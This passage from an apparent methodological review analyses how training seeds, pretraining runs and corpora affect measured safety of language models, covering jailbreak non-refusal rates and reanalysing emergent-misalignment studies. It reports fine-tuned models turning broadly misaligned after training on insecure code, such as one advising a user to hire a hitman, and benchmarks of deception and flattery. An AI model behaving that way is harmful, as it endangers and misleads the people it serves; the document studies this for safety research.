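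Measuring this source of variance takes several complete pretraining runs on the same data, which few groups can afford. Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) released a suitable set in *DataDecide*. They pretrained models on 25 collections of text with three seeds each, and at the largest size, one billion parameters, all 75 runs trained on the full 100 billion tokens. Changing the seed changed both the initialisation and the data order. The paper calls each collection a data recipe, but the term *corpus* avoids confusion with a fine-tuning recipe.

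Chang and colleagues gave each of these 75 base models the same post-training twice, with different seeds, which produced 150 models. The post-training was supervised fine-tuning on about 866,000 examples, 110,800 of them about safety, followed by DPO on about 378,000 preference pairs. It used no dropout and added no weights, so the post-training seed changed only the order of the examples.

### A tree with three levels

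The design is a tree that branches twice. Each corpus leads to three base models, and each base model leads to two post-trained models. Base models are nested in corpora, because the first run on one corpus has no counterpart among the runs on another. For corpus d, base model b and post-training seed s, the random-effects model is

y = μ + D(d) + B(b within d) + P(s within b) + e.

Here y is the *non-refusal rate*, the share of a model's answers that a judge does not label as refusals. The test used 3,212 jailbreak prompts, which are harmful requests worded to get past a model's refusals. Each model answered every prompt 20 times at temperature 1. With 64,240 answers per model, sampling noise has a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points, so nearly all the variation in scores comes from differences between the models.

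The next table shows how each component is estimated from the mean squares. The estimates are in squared percentage points and come from the published standard deviations. V(P) includes the sampling noise, which is small.

| Source | Degrees of freedom | Expected mean square | Standard deviation | Component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 24 | V(P) + 2V(B) + 6V(D) | 3.5 | 12.3 |
| Base model within corpus | 50 | V(P) + 2V(B) | 2.7 | 7.3 |
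| Post-training seed within base model | 75 | V(P) | 2.1 | 4.4 |

The lowest level is not strictly nested, because the 150 models share only two post-training orders. Every base model was post-trained on the same examples, once in the order set by seed 1 and once in the order set by seed 2. If one order happened to weaken refusals in every base model, the nested analysis would count that effect as part of V(P), even though it would be based on comparing just two orders.

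Chang and colleagues also post-trained the three base models pretrained on one corpus with four seeds each and published all 12 rates, which allows a small crossed analysis. Post-training order has a component of about 1.0 that is common to the three base models. The remainder, which includes the interaction between order and base model, is 2.8. With only three base models and four orders, the common component could easily be due to chance, so there is no reason here to expect an order that is safer for one base model to be safer for another.

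### How often the models fail to refuse

Chang and colleagues attribute 49% of the variance in the non-refusal rate to the corpus (95% interval 12% to 70%), 32% to the base model within its corpus (16% to 59%) and 19% to the post-training seed (11% to 37%). These intervals are very wide. The interval for the difference between the last two components includes zero, so it is uncertain which of them is larger.

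One corpus accounts for much of this uncertainty. It contains only the 3% of documents in a larger collection that a classifier rated highest for educational quality. Its models have an average non-refusal rate of 66.4%, while the averages for the other 24 corpora range from 46.4% to 57.6%. The 25 published averages have a variance of 15.4. Differences within corpora contribute V(B)/3 + V(P)/6, or 3.2, and subtracting this leaves the between-corpus component of 12.3, apart from rounding.

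Without the unusual corpus, the variance of the averages falls to 7.7 and the corpus component to 4.5. If the other components stay the same, the corpus then accounts for 28% of the variance, the base model for 45% and the post-training seed for 27%. Whether the corpus or the pretraining run matters more for the rate therefore depends on whether the corpora being compared include one like this. The intervals come from resampling the 25 corpora with replacement, and about 36% of resamples omit the unusual corpus.

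The results also depend on the judge. The next table repeats the analysis with other labels and prompts, using the judges' uncorrected labels. WildGuard is the main judge, and Qwen3Guard is a second model that labels refusals.

| Prompts | Label | Corpus | Base model | Post-training seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Refusal, WildGuard | 51% | 31% | 18% |
| Jailbreaks | Harmful answer, WildGuard | 64% | 24% | 13% |
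| Jailbreaks | Refusal, Qwen3Guard | 23% | 49% | 28% |
| Plain harmful requests | Refusal, WildGuard | 62% | 29% | 9% |
| Harmless requests | Refusal, WildGuard | 12% | 72% | 16% |

For harmless requests, where a refusal is a mistake, the pretraining run clearly has a larger share than the corpus, with an interval of 50% to 89% compared with 0% to 30%. For jailbreaks, changing the judge reverses which of the two has the larger share.

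WildGuard also misses many refusals. Two of the researchers labelled a sample of answers by hand and found that only 53% of those WildGuard counted as non-refusals really were. It rarely counted a non-refusal as a refusal. Correcting for these errors lowers the average non-refusal rate from 52.8% to 27.8%. The variance shares barely change, because the correction multiplies every model's rate by nearly the same factor. The true factor could differ between corpora, for instance if WildGuard misjudges answers from some corpora more often, and part of the corpus share would then be due to WildGuard's error. The hand-labelled sample had about 16 answers per corpus, too few to check this.

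### Which requests they fail to refuse

Two models with the same overall non-refusal rate can fail on different prompts. To measure this, Chang and colleagues treated each model's 3,212 separate non-refusal rates as a profile and calculated the correlation between the profiles of every pair of models.

Sampling noise lowers such correlations. Each rate is estimated from only 20 answers, so even two identical models would not correlate perfectly. The standard correction (Spearman, 1904) divides the observed correlation by √(ρ₁ρ₂), where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the reliabilities of the two profiles. Chang and colleagues estimated each model's reliability by splitting its 20 answers to each prompt into two halves and correlating the resulting profiles. If the halves correlate at r, the reliability of the full set is 2r/(1 + r). Reliability averaged about 0.945 across the 12 models from one corpus. Pairs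 with the same base model had an observed correlation of 0.930, which the correction raised to 0.984.

Averaged over all the corpora, the corrected correlations were as follows.

| What the two models share | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.984 | 0.982–0.985 |
| Corpus, but not base model | 0.811 | 0.804–0.817 |
| Neither | 0.779 | 0.766–0.788 |

A new post-training order hardly changes which prompts a model fails on. A new pretraining run on the same text changes this much more, and changing the text as well adds little. The average change was smallest for a new post-training order and largest for new text in each of the 25 corpora, and also with other judges and on harmless prompts. The shares of the mean rate were less consistent.

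A judge that makes the same mistake on two nearly identical answers could inflate the correlation between models with the same base. Two of the researchers therefore labelled 1,200 answers from four models without knowing which model had written them. Sharing a base model raised the uncorrected correlation by 0.156 (interval 0.036 to 0.294) with their labels, and by 0.203 with the judge's labels on the same answers. This suggests that the effect is unlikely to come from the judge alone, though the judge may exaggerate it.

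### Two outcomes, two rankings

A small invented example shows how the rate and the profile can disagree.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 70% | 30% | 10% | 50% |
| Model B | 80% | 60% | 20% | 0% | 40% |
| Model C | 10% | 30% | 70% | 90% | 50% |

A and B differ by ten points on average, but their profiles have a correlation of 1. A and C have the same average, but their correlation is −1. A difference that is the same for every prompt doesn't affect the correlation, and differences that cancel out across prompts don't affect the average.

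In the random-effects model, the rate of one model on prompt m has additional terms for the prompt and its interactions:

y = μ + D + B + P + Q(m) + DQ + BQ + PQ + e.

Q is the general difficulty of the prompt, and interactions such as BQ are effects specific to a prompt, in this case the prompt-specific part of a base model's behaviour. Averaging over 3,212 prompts keeps D, B and P and nearly eliminates the interactions. The correlation keeps the interactions and removes D, B and P, because these shift all of a model's rates equally.

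If all the models' rates vary about equally across prompts, the correlation between two models is the share of that variance they have in common. Every pair shares 77.9% of the variance, which comes from differences in prompt difficulty. Sharing a corpus adds 3.2 percentage points and sharing a base model adds another 17.3, which leaves 1.6 for the post-training order. Dividing each of the last three figures by their sum gives shares comparable to those for the mean rate.

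| Source | Share of differences in the mean rate | Share of differences in the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 49% | 14% |
| Pretraining run | 32% | 78% |
| Post-training order | 19% | 7% |

In the models from one corpus, the effect of the pretraining run on the mean rate has a standard deviation of 2.7 points, while the interaction between run and prompt has a standard deviation of roughly 14 points on a single prompt. If the 14-point deviations were independent across prompts, they would change the average over 3,212 prompts by only about 0.25 points. Most of the differences between pretraining runs therefore don't show up in a benchmark score.

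Which factor matters most depends on the outcome. A developer who wants fewer non-refusals overall has reason to look at the corpus, if the options include very unusual ones. Someone who tests a model for particular weaknesses will probably need to repeat the test after a new pretraining run, even on the same data. If a model failed to refuse a prompt at least nine times in ten, another model with the same base did so too in 75% of cases, compared with 61% for a model from another run on the same corpus. Each base model's profile of non-refusals was specific enough for Chang and colleagues to match all 75 base models with their second post-trained version.

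### Training again with the same seeds

The base models differ in their seeds and in the rounding errors that build up as the GPUs run. To separate the two effects, Chang and colleagues pretrained one base model twice more from its original seed, with identical starting weights and data order. Weights in such runs differed by a few parts in a million after the first update and by about 2% after 100 updates. By the end of pretraining, the distance between the first rerun and the original was 94% of the distance between two runs with different seeds.

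After post-training, models from the same pretraining seed had an average correlation of 0.844. With the same corpus, models from different seeds averaged 0.814 and models from a shared base model averaged 0.985, so sharing the seed closed only about 18% of the gap. Hardware differences can't explain this, because the two reruns used the same GPU type and software and still correlated at only 0.851.

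Even the 18% may be too high, because the two reruns also correlated slightly better than average with the corpus's other base models, at 0.824. On harmless prompts, sharing a seed brought no advantage. Repeating other seeds could give a somewhat different figure.

Post-training was far more repeatable. Chang and colleagues repeated it for 12 of their models with the same seeds, changing only how the work was divided among the GPUs. The corrected correlation between the two versions was 0.9999. The published differences in their non-refusal rates imply that repeating the training adds a standard deviation of about 0.4 points, including sampling noise. The corresponding variance, 0.16, is about 4% of the variance component for the post-training seed, so that component does measure the effect of the order of the examples.

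Rounding therefore had almost no effect over about 16,000 updates of post-training, but produced nearly a new model during pretraining. This is probably because post-training takes smaller steps and starts from weights that are already well developed. The close agreement between repeated post-training runs is useful evidence about fine-tuning in general, although Chang and colleagues trained all the weights rather than using LoRA.

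### Crediting initialisation or order

Two further pretraining runs each combined the initialisation of one released base model with the data order of another. Together with the two original runs, they form a crossed design of initialisation and data order.

| | Data order 1 | Data order 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Initialisation 1 | Base model 1 | New run |
| Initialisation 2 | New run | Base model 2 |

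Models in the same row share only the initialisation, models in the same column share only the order, and models on a diagonal share neither. After post-training, the average correlations were 0.822, 0.822 and 0.823 respectively. Neither the initialisation nor the order had a detectable effect of its own on which prompts the models failed to refuse.

The published intervals for these differences are narrower than ±0.01, but they account only for the choice of prompts. Leaving out one base model at a time gives standard errors of 0.04 to 0.05, nearly a third of the advantage from sharing a base model. A substantial effect of initialisation or order could therefore go undetected in these four runs alone. Every pair that shared either initialisation or order also had one run on the original hardware and one on the new, which might have hidden a small effect.

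The same-seed reruns are stronger evidence. They shared the initialisation, the order and any interaction between them, but together these accounted for only about 18% of the run-specific variation. The other 82% appeared with all three fixed, so it would be wrong to attribute the differences between pretraining runs to either initialisation or order. Changing the seed is only one of several ways to get a different run, and fixing it would not reproduce the same base model, so anyone who needs the same behaviour has to keep the weights.

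Other pretraining experiments are consistent with this. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that benchmark scores of 1.3-billion-parameter models varied substantially when the data order was fixed and only the initialisation changed. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small models on geometric facts about cities, changing only the seed, and fine-tuned each on a new kind of question. Accuracy on combinations of cities missing from the fine-tuning data ranged from 7% to 50%, although the pretraining losses were all within 5% of one another.

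Yang and Park also took ten runs and paired their initialisations with one another's data orders. A run's original score didn't predict how well its initialisation would do with other orders, or how well its order would do with other initialisations. This suggests that initialisation and order interact, but with only one run per combination, the result could equally be noise between reruns, which Chang and colleagues found to be large in pretraining.

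Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of the pretrained models with 14 data orders each. For most of them, the order changed accuracy much less than a new pretraining seed did. Only models whose accuracy was near the threshold for learning the general rule were sensitive to the order. The influence of fine-tuning order may depend on the base model, so the effect measured on a single base model could be large or small by chance.

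### How many base models a comparison needs

Chang and colleagues measured how often training one model on each of two corpora would mislead a developer about which corpus leads to safer models. They checked every such comparison in their data against the averages of all six models per corpus. The single models gave the opposite ranking in 23.4% of cases, with an interval of 17.6% to 29.3%. The rate was 45%, close to chance, when the averages were less than a point apart, and 14.8% when they were at least two points apart.

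Magnusson and colleagues ranked corpora by the general ability of a single 150-million-parameter model trained on each. This ranking predicted the better corpus at a billion parameters in about 80% of pairs. Ranking corpora by safety with a single full-size model was no more reliable.

The variance components explain the reversals. With b base models and s post-training seeds for each, the standard error of a corpus's average rate is

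√[V(B)/b + V(P)/(bs)].

| Base models | Post-training seeds for each | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.44 |
| 1 | 4 | 2.93 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.43 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.99 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.69 |

Estimating a corpus's effect from one base model gives a standard error of 3.44 points, about as large as the standard deviation of the true corpus effects (3.5 points). Averaging over three base models reduces the standard error to 1.99. If the effects are normally distributed, that would lower the chance of ranking two randomly chosen corpora wrongly from about 25% to 16%.

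Repeating only post-training helps much less. Even with unlimited post-training seeds, the standard error for one base model would still be about 2.7 points. But most researchers only have the compute to repeat post-training, which took about 30 GPU-hours per model in this study, compared with about 745 for a pretraining run.

A company that fine-tunes only one model can ignore these differences between base models. They matter when researchers test a method on one base model and make a claim about models in general. Comparing two methods on the same base model cancels only the base model's average effect across methods.

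### Other safety data and other sizes

All these shares apply to one post-training recipe. To see how much they depend on that recipe, Chang and colleagues replaced the 110,800 safety examples with an equal number from other public collections, keeping the number of refusals of harmful requests the same. For the corpus they studied most closely, the average non-refusal rate fell from 49% to 25%. This 24-point drop is far larger than the standard deviation of any source of randomness in the study.

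With the new safety data, sharing a base model still raised the correlation between profiles by 0.178, almost the same as before. But two models with the same base and different safety data had a correlation of only 0.558, compared with 0.814 for models with different bases and the same safety data. When both differed, the correlation was 0.470. Sharing a base model therefore added 0.088 when the safety data differed, about half as much as when the safety data was the same. The pretraining run has a lasting effect on a model's weaknesses, but the choice of safety examples can have a larger one.

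The largest models in the study have a billion parameters, far fewer than most chat models in use. Models with 150 and 300 million parameters showed the same pattern on one corpus, though the pretraining run had a somewhat larger effect. Nobody has shown whether this effect continues to shrink in larger models.

The post-training seed here affects training on examples that teach refusals, whereas Fraser and colleagues studied harmless fine-tuning. Harmless fine-tuning would add a fourth level to the tree. The weights of the post-trained models are public, so an experimenter could fine-tune the six models from one corpus on Dolly, using three seeds for each. Those 18 short runs would give a first estimate of whether the loss of refusals depends more on the fine-tuning seed or on the starting model.

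## Emergent misalignment judged on two seeds

Chang and colleagues could separate three sources of variance because they had 150 models. Researchers studying emergent misalignment (broad misbehaviour after fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task) usually run each recipe one to five times, and often decide from those few runs whether the effect exists.

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, summarise the 2025 experiment in which they discovered emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code and no comment on the flaw. The model then gave misaligned answers to selected questions unrelated to code 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. For example, the fine-tuned model advised a user who was fed up with her husband to consider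 hiring a hitman. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it.

### Two seeds for twelve models

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested how widespread emergent misalignment is. They used LoRA to fine-tune 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters, separately on insecure code and on secure code, with seeds 100 and 200 for each. Each fine-tuned model completed 240 unfinished sentences three times, and a judge scored every completion from 0 to 10, where 10 is fully aligned.

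The next table shows each seed's gap, which is the average score after fine-tuning on secure code minus the average after fine-tuning on insecure code. A positive gap means insecure code did more damage. The p-values come from comparing the completions of the two fine-tuned models.

| Model | Gap, seed 100 | p | Gap, seed 200 | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | < 0.001 | 4.42 | < 0.001 |
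| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | < 0.001 | 1.21 | < 0.001 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 | 0.051 | 2.06 | < 0.001 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 | 0.205 | 2.29 | 0.010 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 | 0.192 | 1.00 | < 0.001 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.057 | −0.37 | 0.038 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.22 | 0.287 | 0.18 | 0.387 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 0.29 | 0.289 | 0.24 | 0.376 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | −0.28 | 0.274 | 0.28 | 0.265 |
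| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.11 | 0.732 | 0.35 | 0.299 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −1.46 | 0.151 | −0.48 | 0.653 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.07 | 0.853 | – | – |

Schreiber and Goldstein call emergent misalignment consistent if the gap is positive and significant on both seeds, and partial if this is true of only one. By this rule, two of the 12 models show it consistently, which is the headline figure of 17%. Three show it partially, six do not show it, and the last has no result for seed 200.

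### Counting significant results

A significant result on one seed and a non-significant result on the other can easily be compatible, even though the word "partial" suggests that the two seeds disagreed. To test whether they disagree, we have to compare the two gaps with each other.

Schreiber and Goldstein did not report this test, but their published p-values allow a rough version. For Llama-3.1-70B with seed 100, a p-value of 0.051 puts the gap 1.95 standard errors from zero, so the standard error is 0.99/1.95, or 0.51. If seed 200 had the same standard error, the difference of 1.07 between the two gaps would have a standard error of 0.72 and a p-value of about 0.14. The same calculation gives p-values of about 0.07 for Qwen3-30B-Base and 0.49 for DeepSeek-V3.1-Base. The difference between seeds is not significant in any of the three partial cases.

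The two seeds' results differ most clearly for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which the rule puts in the "no" group. Its gap is 0.33 with one seed and −0.37 with seed 200, and the difference between them has a p-value of about 0.005. With seed 200, insecure code left the model significantly better aligned than secure code did, which a count of significant positive gaps misses. These calculations also treat all completions as independent, although every model completed the same 240 sentences. Comparing the seeds sentence by sentence would probably be more sensitive and might find further differences.

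The tests were also much weaker for some models than for others. Scores between 0 and 10 cannot have a standard deviation above about 5, so with 720 completions each from the secure and insecure versions of a model, the standard error of the gap between their mean scores would be at most 5 × √(2/720), or 0.26. The p-value for DeepSeek-V3.1-Base with seed 100 implies a standard error of 1.06. Schreiber and Goldstein excluded samples marked as code, and this model must have lost most of its completions that way. If equal numbers remained for the two versions, each had at most about 45.

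DeepSeek-V3.1-Base has an average gap of 1.82 and counts as partial, while Qwen3-235B has a smaller average gap of 1.12 but counts as consistent. Their labels differ because of the precision of the tests.

Requiring significance on both seeds also lowers the chance of detecting a real effect. If each test has 80% power, an affected model will reach significance on both seeds 64% of the time, on one seed 32% of the time and on neither 4% of the time. Requiring significance on all of five seeds would lower the chance of detection to 33%. If six models were equally affected and each test had 57% power, we would expect about two consistent models, three partial ones and one with no effect. Equally affected models could therefore produce a count similar to the published one.

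Schreiber and Goldstein had good reason to require two seeds. Betley and colleagues' first study relied on eight questions that they had picked for their interesting answers. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the misalignment rate was only 6%. With 12 models and one seed each, there is a 26% chance that at least one unaffected model will show a significant positive gap. Requiring two seeds reduces this to less than 1%. A second seed also guards against an unusual training run, which no number of extra completions can detect. Schreiber and Goldstein checked that their two consistent cases did not depend on how they scored misalignment or on whether they corrected for the number of tests. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), from another group, supports one of these cases, as it also found that Qwen3-235B became less aligned after training on insecure code.

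The rule therefore gives good evidence of an effect in the models that pass, but it does not show that the other models are unaffected. Averaging the two seeds summarizes the same data better than reporting "one out of two". The average gap is 1.53 for Llama-3.1-70B, 1.82 for DeepSeek-V3.1-Base and 0.67 for Qwen3-30B-Base, with approximate standard errors of 0.36, 0.69 and 0.18. All three gaps are at least 2.6 standard errors above zero. The standard errors cover only the noise of the test, and the averages are probably a little too high because these models were selected for having at least one significant seed.

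The same problem affects the advice to stop training early. Schreiber and Goldstein defined a safe checkpoint as the latest one at which the gap was not significant, and found that these checkpoints retained 93% of the learned coding behaviour on average. But a weak test can miss a real gap and so count later checkpoints as safe. For DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, the latest safe checkpoint came at step 36 of 40. For Qwen3-235B, it came at step 24 with one seed, retaining 97% of the coding behaviour, and at step 12 with the other, retaining 75%. A developer who chose the stopping point from one run could therefore stop too late in the next.

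### Whether seed 200 did more harm

Five models have a significant positive gap on at least one seed. In all five, the gap is larger with seed 200, by 0.85 points on average. The three models with a significant gap on only one seed all have it on seed 200. The seed could have a real effect that is common to all the models.

The variance components below were calculated for this report from the published gaps, using a two-way random-effects analysis with models and seeds as crossed factors. Schreiber and Goldstein report no such analysis. The remainder combines the interaction between model and seed with test noise.

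| | Five models with a significant positive gap | All eleven models with two seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 1.35 | 1.48 |
| Seed | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Remainder | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Seed's share of the total | 19% | 5% |
| Average excess with seed 200 | 0.85 | 0.47 |

The five models were selected for having a large gap on at least one seed, so they are not a fair sample. Including the other six reduces the seed's share from 19% to 5%. Among those six, seed 200 gave the larger gap in three and the smaller in three.

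The evidence for a shared seed effect is weak and comes from a pattern nobody predicted. Across all eleven models, the average excess of 0.47 has a p-value of 0.03, but without DeepSeek-V3.1 the p-value rises to 0.06. If the seed number had no effect, all three partial cases would still fall on the same seed a quarter of the time.

Two seeds also give almost no information about how much scores vary between seeds in general. The seed component of 0.10 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.31 points. Even if we treat the remainder as exactly known, the 95% interval for that standard deviation runs from 0.07 to 10.7 points, and the upper end exceeds the width of the scoring scale.

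If the shared effect is real, shuffle order is a plausible cause. All the models trained on the same code examples, so a seed that sets the shuffle could have given them all the same order, and one seed's order may have been more harmful than the other's. Initialisation is a less likely cause because the models mostly have weight matrices of different sizes, so the same seed would give them unrelated starting values. Dropout cannot be the cause because the recipe did not use it.

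Schreiber and Goldstein do not say what their seed controls, and seeds control different things in common training tools. The general seed in Hugging Face's *Trainer* also sets the data order by default. The Qwen models in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* were fine-tuned with the Tinker service, whose LoRA settings include a seed for the adapter's starting values, according to Thinking Machines' *tinker.types.LoraConfig*. With a seed of that kind, a shift common to all the models would probably be due to chance.

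A small experiment could settle this. An experimenter could take one affected model, such as Qwen3-30B-Base, save two shuffle orders, and train the model on both kinds of code, using each order with five initialisations. If one order were consistently more harmful across the initialisations, the experimenter could test the other models with the same two orders.

### 3,200 answers from four runs

In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) tested whether the training method matters by training the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code, once with LoRA and once with full fine-tuning. Each fine-tuned model answered Betley and colleagues' eight questions, normally 100 times each. The rates below are the share of all answers that were both coherent and misaligned.

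| Seed | LoRA, instruct | LoRA, base | Full, instruct | Full, base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.75% | 4.00% | 0.12% | 0.00% |
| 1 | 5.12% | 1.75% | 0.62% | 0.12% |
| 2 | 5.50% | 3.12% | 0.75% | 0.00% |
| 3 | 2.88% | 1.62% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 4 | 0.12% | 0.88% | 0.00% | 0.12% |
| 1 to 4 pooled | 3.41% | 1.84% | 0.34% | 0.06% |

The main result pools seeds 1 to 4. For the instruction-tuned model, 109 of 3,200 answers were misaligned after LoRA and 11 of 3,200 after full fine-tuning. If all the answers were independent, the LoRA rate of 3.41% would have a standard error of 0.32 points, and the difference between the methods would be about nine standard errors from zero.

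But the answers come from only four runs, and answers from the same run resemble one another. In seed 2, 44 of 800 answers were misaligned, and in seed 4 just one was. For r runs with n answers each, the variance of the pooled rate is

[p(1 − p)/(rn)] × [1 + (n − 1)ρ],

where ρ is the correlation between two answers from the same run. Statisticians call the second factor the *design effect*. The four rates have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, so their mean has a standard error of 1.24, nearly four times the figure for independent answers. This corresponds to a design effect of 14.9 and a correlation of only 0.017. The 3,200 answers are about as informative as 215 independent ones would be.

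A tiny correlation has such a large effect because it applies to every pair among 800 answers. More answers from the same four models would hardly help, because the standard error would stay at about 1.2 points even with unlimited answers.

| How the LoRA rate is calculated | Mean | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,200 independent answers | 3.41% | 0.32 | 2.8% to 4.0% |
| Four runs, seeds 1 to 4 | 3.41% | 1.24 | −0.5% to 7.3% |
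| Five runs, seeds 0 to 4 | 3.68% | 1.00 | 0.9% to 6.4% |

The lower limit of −0.5% is impossible for a rate, a sign that the normal approximation is poor with four runs so close to zero. The interval still shows how little four runs can establish. When each run counts as one observation, the difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning has a p-value of about 0.09 with seeds 1 to 4 and 0.03 with all five seeds. LoRA therefore probably did cause more misalignment in this model, but the evidence is far weaker than the comparison of 109 with 11 suggests.

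Drake and Eberstadt used a bootstrap clustered by question, so they did not have to assume that answers to the same question were independent. They report a difference of 3.31 points between insecure and secure code after LoRA, with a 95% interval of 0.84 to 6.28. Answers to the same question do resemble one another. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the original experiment with GPT-4o, insecure code lowered the alignment score by 32 points out of 100 on a question about the model's wish, but by only 2 on the one about the husband. However, Drake and Eberstadt describe clustering by question but not by run. An interval calculated from the four runs would go from −0.7 to 7.3 points.

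The first three seeds show how a small sample can hide variation. They gave rates of 4.75%, 5.12% and 5.50%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. Test noise could account for up to 0.8 points, so an experimenter who stopped there could reasonably have concluded that the training seed made no difference. The next two seeds gave 2.88% and 0.12%. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* also reports three seeds, with rates of 4.25%, 1.75% and 2.75% after 180 steps on insecure code. These rates are all multiples of 0.25%, which suggests that each model gave 400 answers. If so, test noise could explain the spread, but three seeds are too few to show that it does.

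With LoRA, the instruction-tuned model gave significantly more misaligned answers after training on insecure code than after training on secure code in every seed except seed 4. If Drake and Eberstadt had trained only two of the five seeds, there would have been a 40% chance that Schreiber and Goldstein's counting rule classed the effect as partial, because four of the ten possible pairs include seed 4.

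The yes-or-no measure may exaggerate how different seed 4 was. Drake and Eberstadt also measured how far training moved the model's internal activations in a direction associated with misaligned answers. In seed 4, insecure code still moved them further than secure code did, 6.6 units against 2.0. So insecure code had changed this model in the usual direction, but too little to affect many answers.

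Seed 4 also had the lowest rate with LoRA on the base model, and the rates of the base and instruction-tuned models have a correlation of 0.72 across the five seeds. With only five pairs, this could be chance (p ≈ 0.17). If the correlation is real, it could come from either shuffle order or initialisation. The two models have weight matrices of the same sizes, so the same seed may have given both the same LoRA starting values as well as the same data order.

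The full fine-tuning runs do not settle whether initialisation caused the spread under LoRA. They add no new weights to initialise and varied much less, but rates this close to zero have almost no room to vary, whatever the source.

The spread between seeds also matters for results from a single run. Drake and Eberstadt trained one LoRA adapter per rank and found 10.4% misaligned answers at rank 1, 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. Their p-value of 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ for the difference between ranks 1 and 64 accounts only for the randomness of the answers. If the standard deviation between seeds is 2.2 points at every rank, as it was at rank 32, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 3.1 points. The 9.1-point drop from rank 1 to rank 64 is then 2.9 standard deviations, which is still fairly strong evidence, but the differences between neighbouring ranks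 could be noise. The order also reversed at a lower learning rate, where the rank-1 adapter learned nothing, so Drake and Eberstadt attribute the pattern to rank and learning rate together.

### 104 pairs with one seed each

A study with a fixed amount of compute can also use it to cover more models and datasets instead of more seeds. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) did this in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* for EMERGE, a benchmark that measures eight kinds of misbehaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and flattery. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. They ran each of the 104 combinations once, all with the same LoRA configuration.

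For each behaviour, they compared its rate r after fine-tuning with its rate r₀ before:

Δ = (r − r₀)/(1 − r₀).

A Δ of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the model misbehaves every time. Ministral-3-14B was the most susceptible, with an average Δ of 0.565 across behaviours and datasets, while Qwen3.8-27B barely changed, at 0.001.

The 95% intervals are very narrow. Gemma-3-12B's score of 0.220, for example, has an interval of 0.213 to 0.225. Domingues and colleagues calculated the intervals by resampling the test items, and they state that this does not capture variation between training seeds. They still treat two models as tied only if their intervals overlap, which leaves just one pair of neighbouring models in the ranking tied.

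How many of the other differences are statistically significant depends on σ, the standard deviation between runs of one combination. If the runs are independent, the difference between two models' averages over 13 datasets has a standard error of σ√(2/13), or 0.39σ. The table shows how small σ would have to be for a difference to be significant at the 5% level, ignoring test noise.

| Neighbours in the ranking | Difference in average Δ | Largest σ |
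|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B and Llama-3.3-70B | 0.259 | 0.34 |
| Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-8B | 0.070 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B | 0.016 | 0.02 |
| Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-32B | 0.020 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3-32B and Gemma-4-31B | 0.118 | 0.15 |

The top and bottom of the ranking are probably reliable, but the order of the four models in the middle would be uncertain even if runs varied by only a few hundredths. The ranking may be even less certain than this suggests, because the runs may not be independent. If every run used the same seed number, all 13 adapters of a model may have had the same starting values, and averaging over datasets would not reduce the effect of that shared initialisation.

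Twelve of the 13 datasets have a matched control trained with the same prompts and seed but harmless answers. Domingues and colleagues conclude that training randomness cannot cause a difference between the harmful version and its control. This is too strong, because sharing a seed removes only the part of its effect that is the same in both runs. Drake and Eberstadt also trained on secure and insecure code with the same seeds, and the difference still ranged from 0 to 5.5 points because the seed affected the insecure runs much more than the secure ones. Still, harmless answers to the same prompts caused almost no misalignment on average in the EMERGE controls, which is strong evidence that the harmful answers are responsible.

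The benchmark's other main finding is that models with the same overall misalignment rate can misbehave in different ways. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the eight original questions, the largest difference in any one behaviour was typically 0.28. Domingues and colleagues compare this with 0.07, the difference they found when they scored the same model on different samples of test items. A second run of the same recipe would be a better comparison, because it would show how much each behaviour varies when only the seed changes. In Chang and colleagues' models, changing the post-training order had little effect on which requests a model failed to refuse, but those runs did not involve LoRA or harmful training data.

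Training each model on 13 different datasets measures its general susceptibility better than training it with 13 seeds on one dataset would, and the ranking changes little when any one dataset is left out. But with one run per combination, the design can't separate an unusual reaction of one model to one dataset from an unusual run. Repeating 20 of the 104 combinations with a second seed would add about a fifth to the training compute. If σ were similar everywhere, those 20 pairs would estimate it with a margin of about 25% below and 45% above, enough to tell which places in the ranking reflect real differences between models.

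## What papers report about seeds, order and data

Domingues and colleagues state that they trained each of their 104 combinations once. Many papers are less clear, and readers often can't tell whether a reported spread comes from initialisation, shuffle order, the data or the safety test.

### Random seeds in 85 papers

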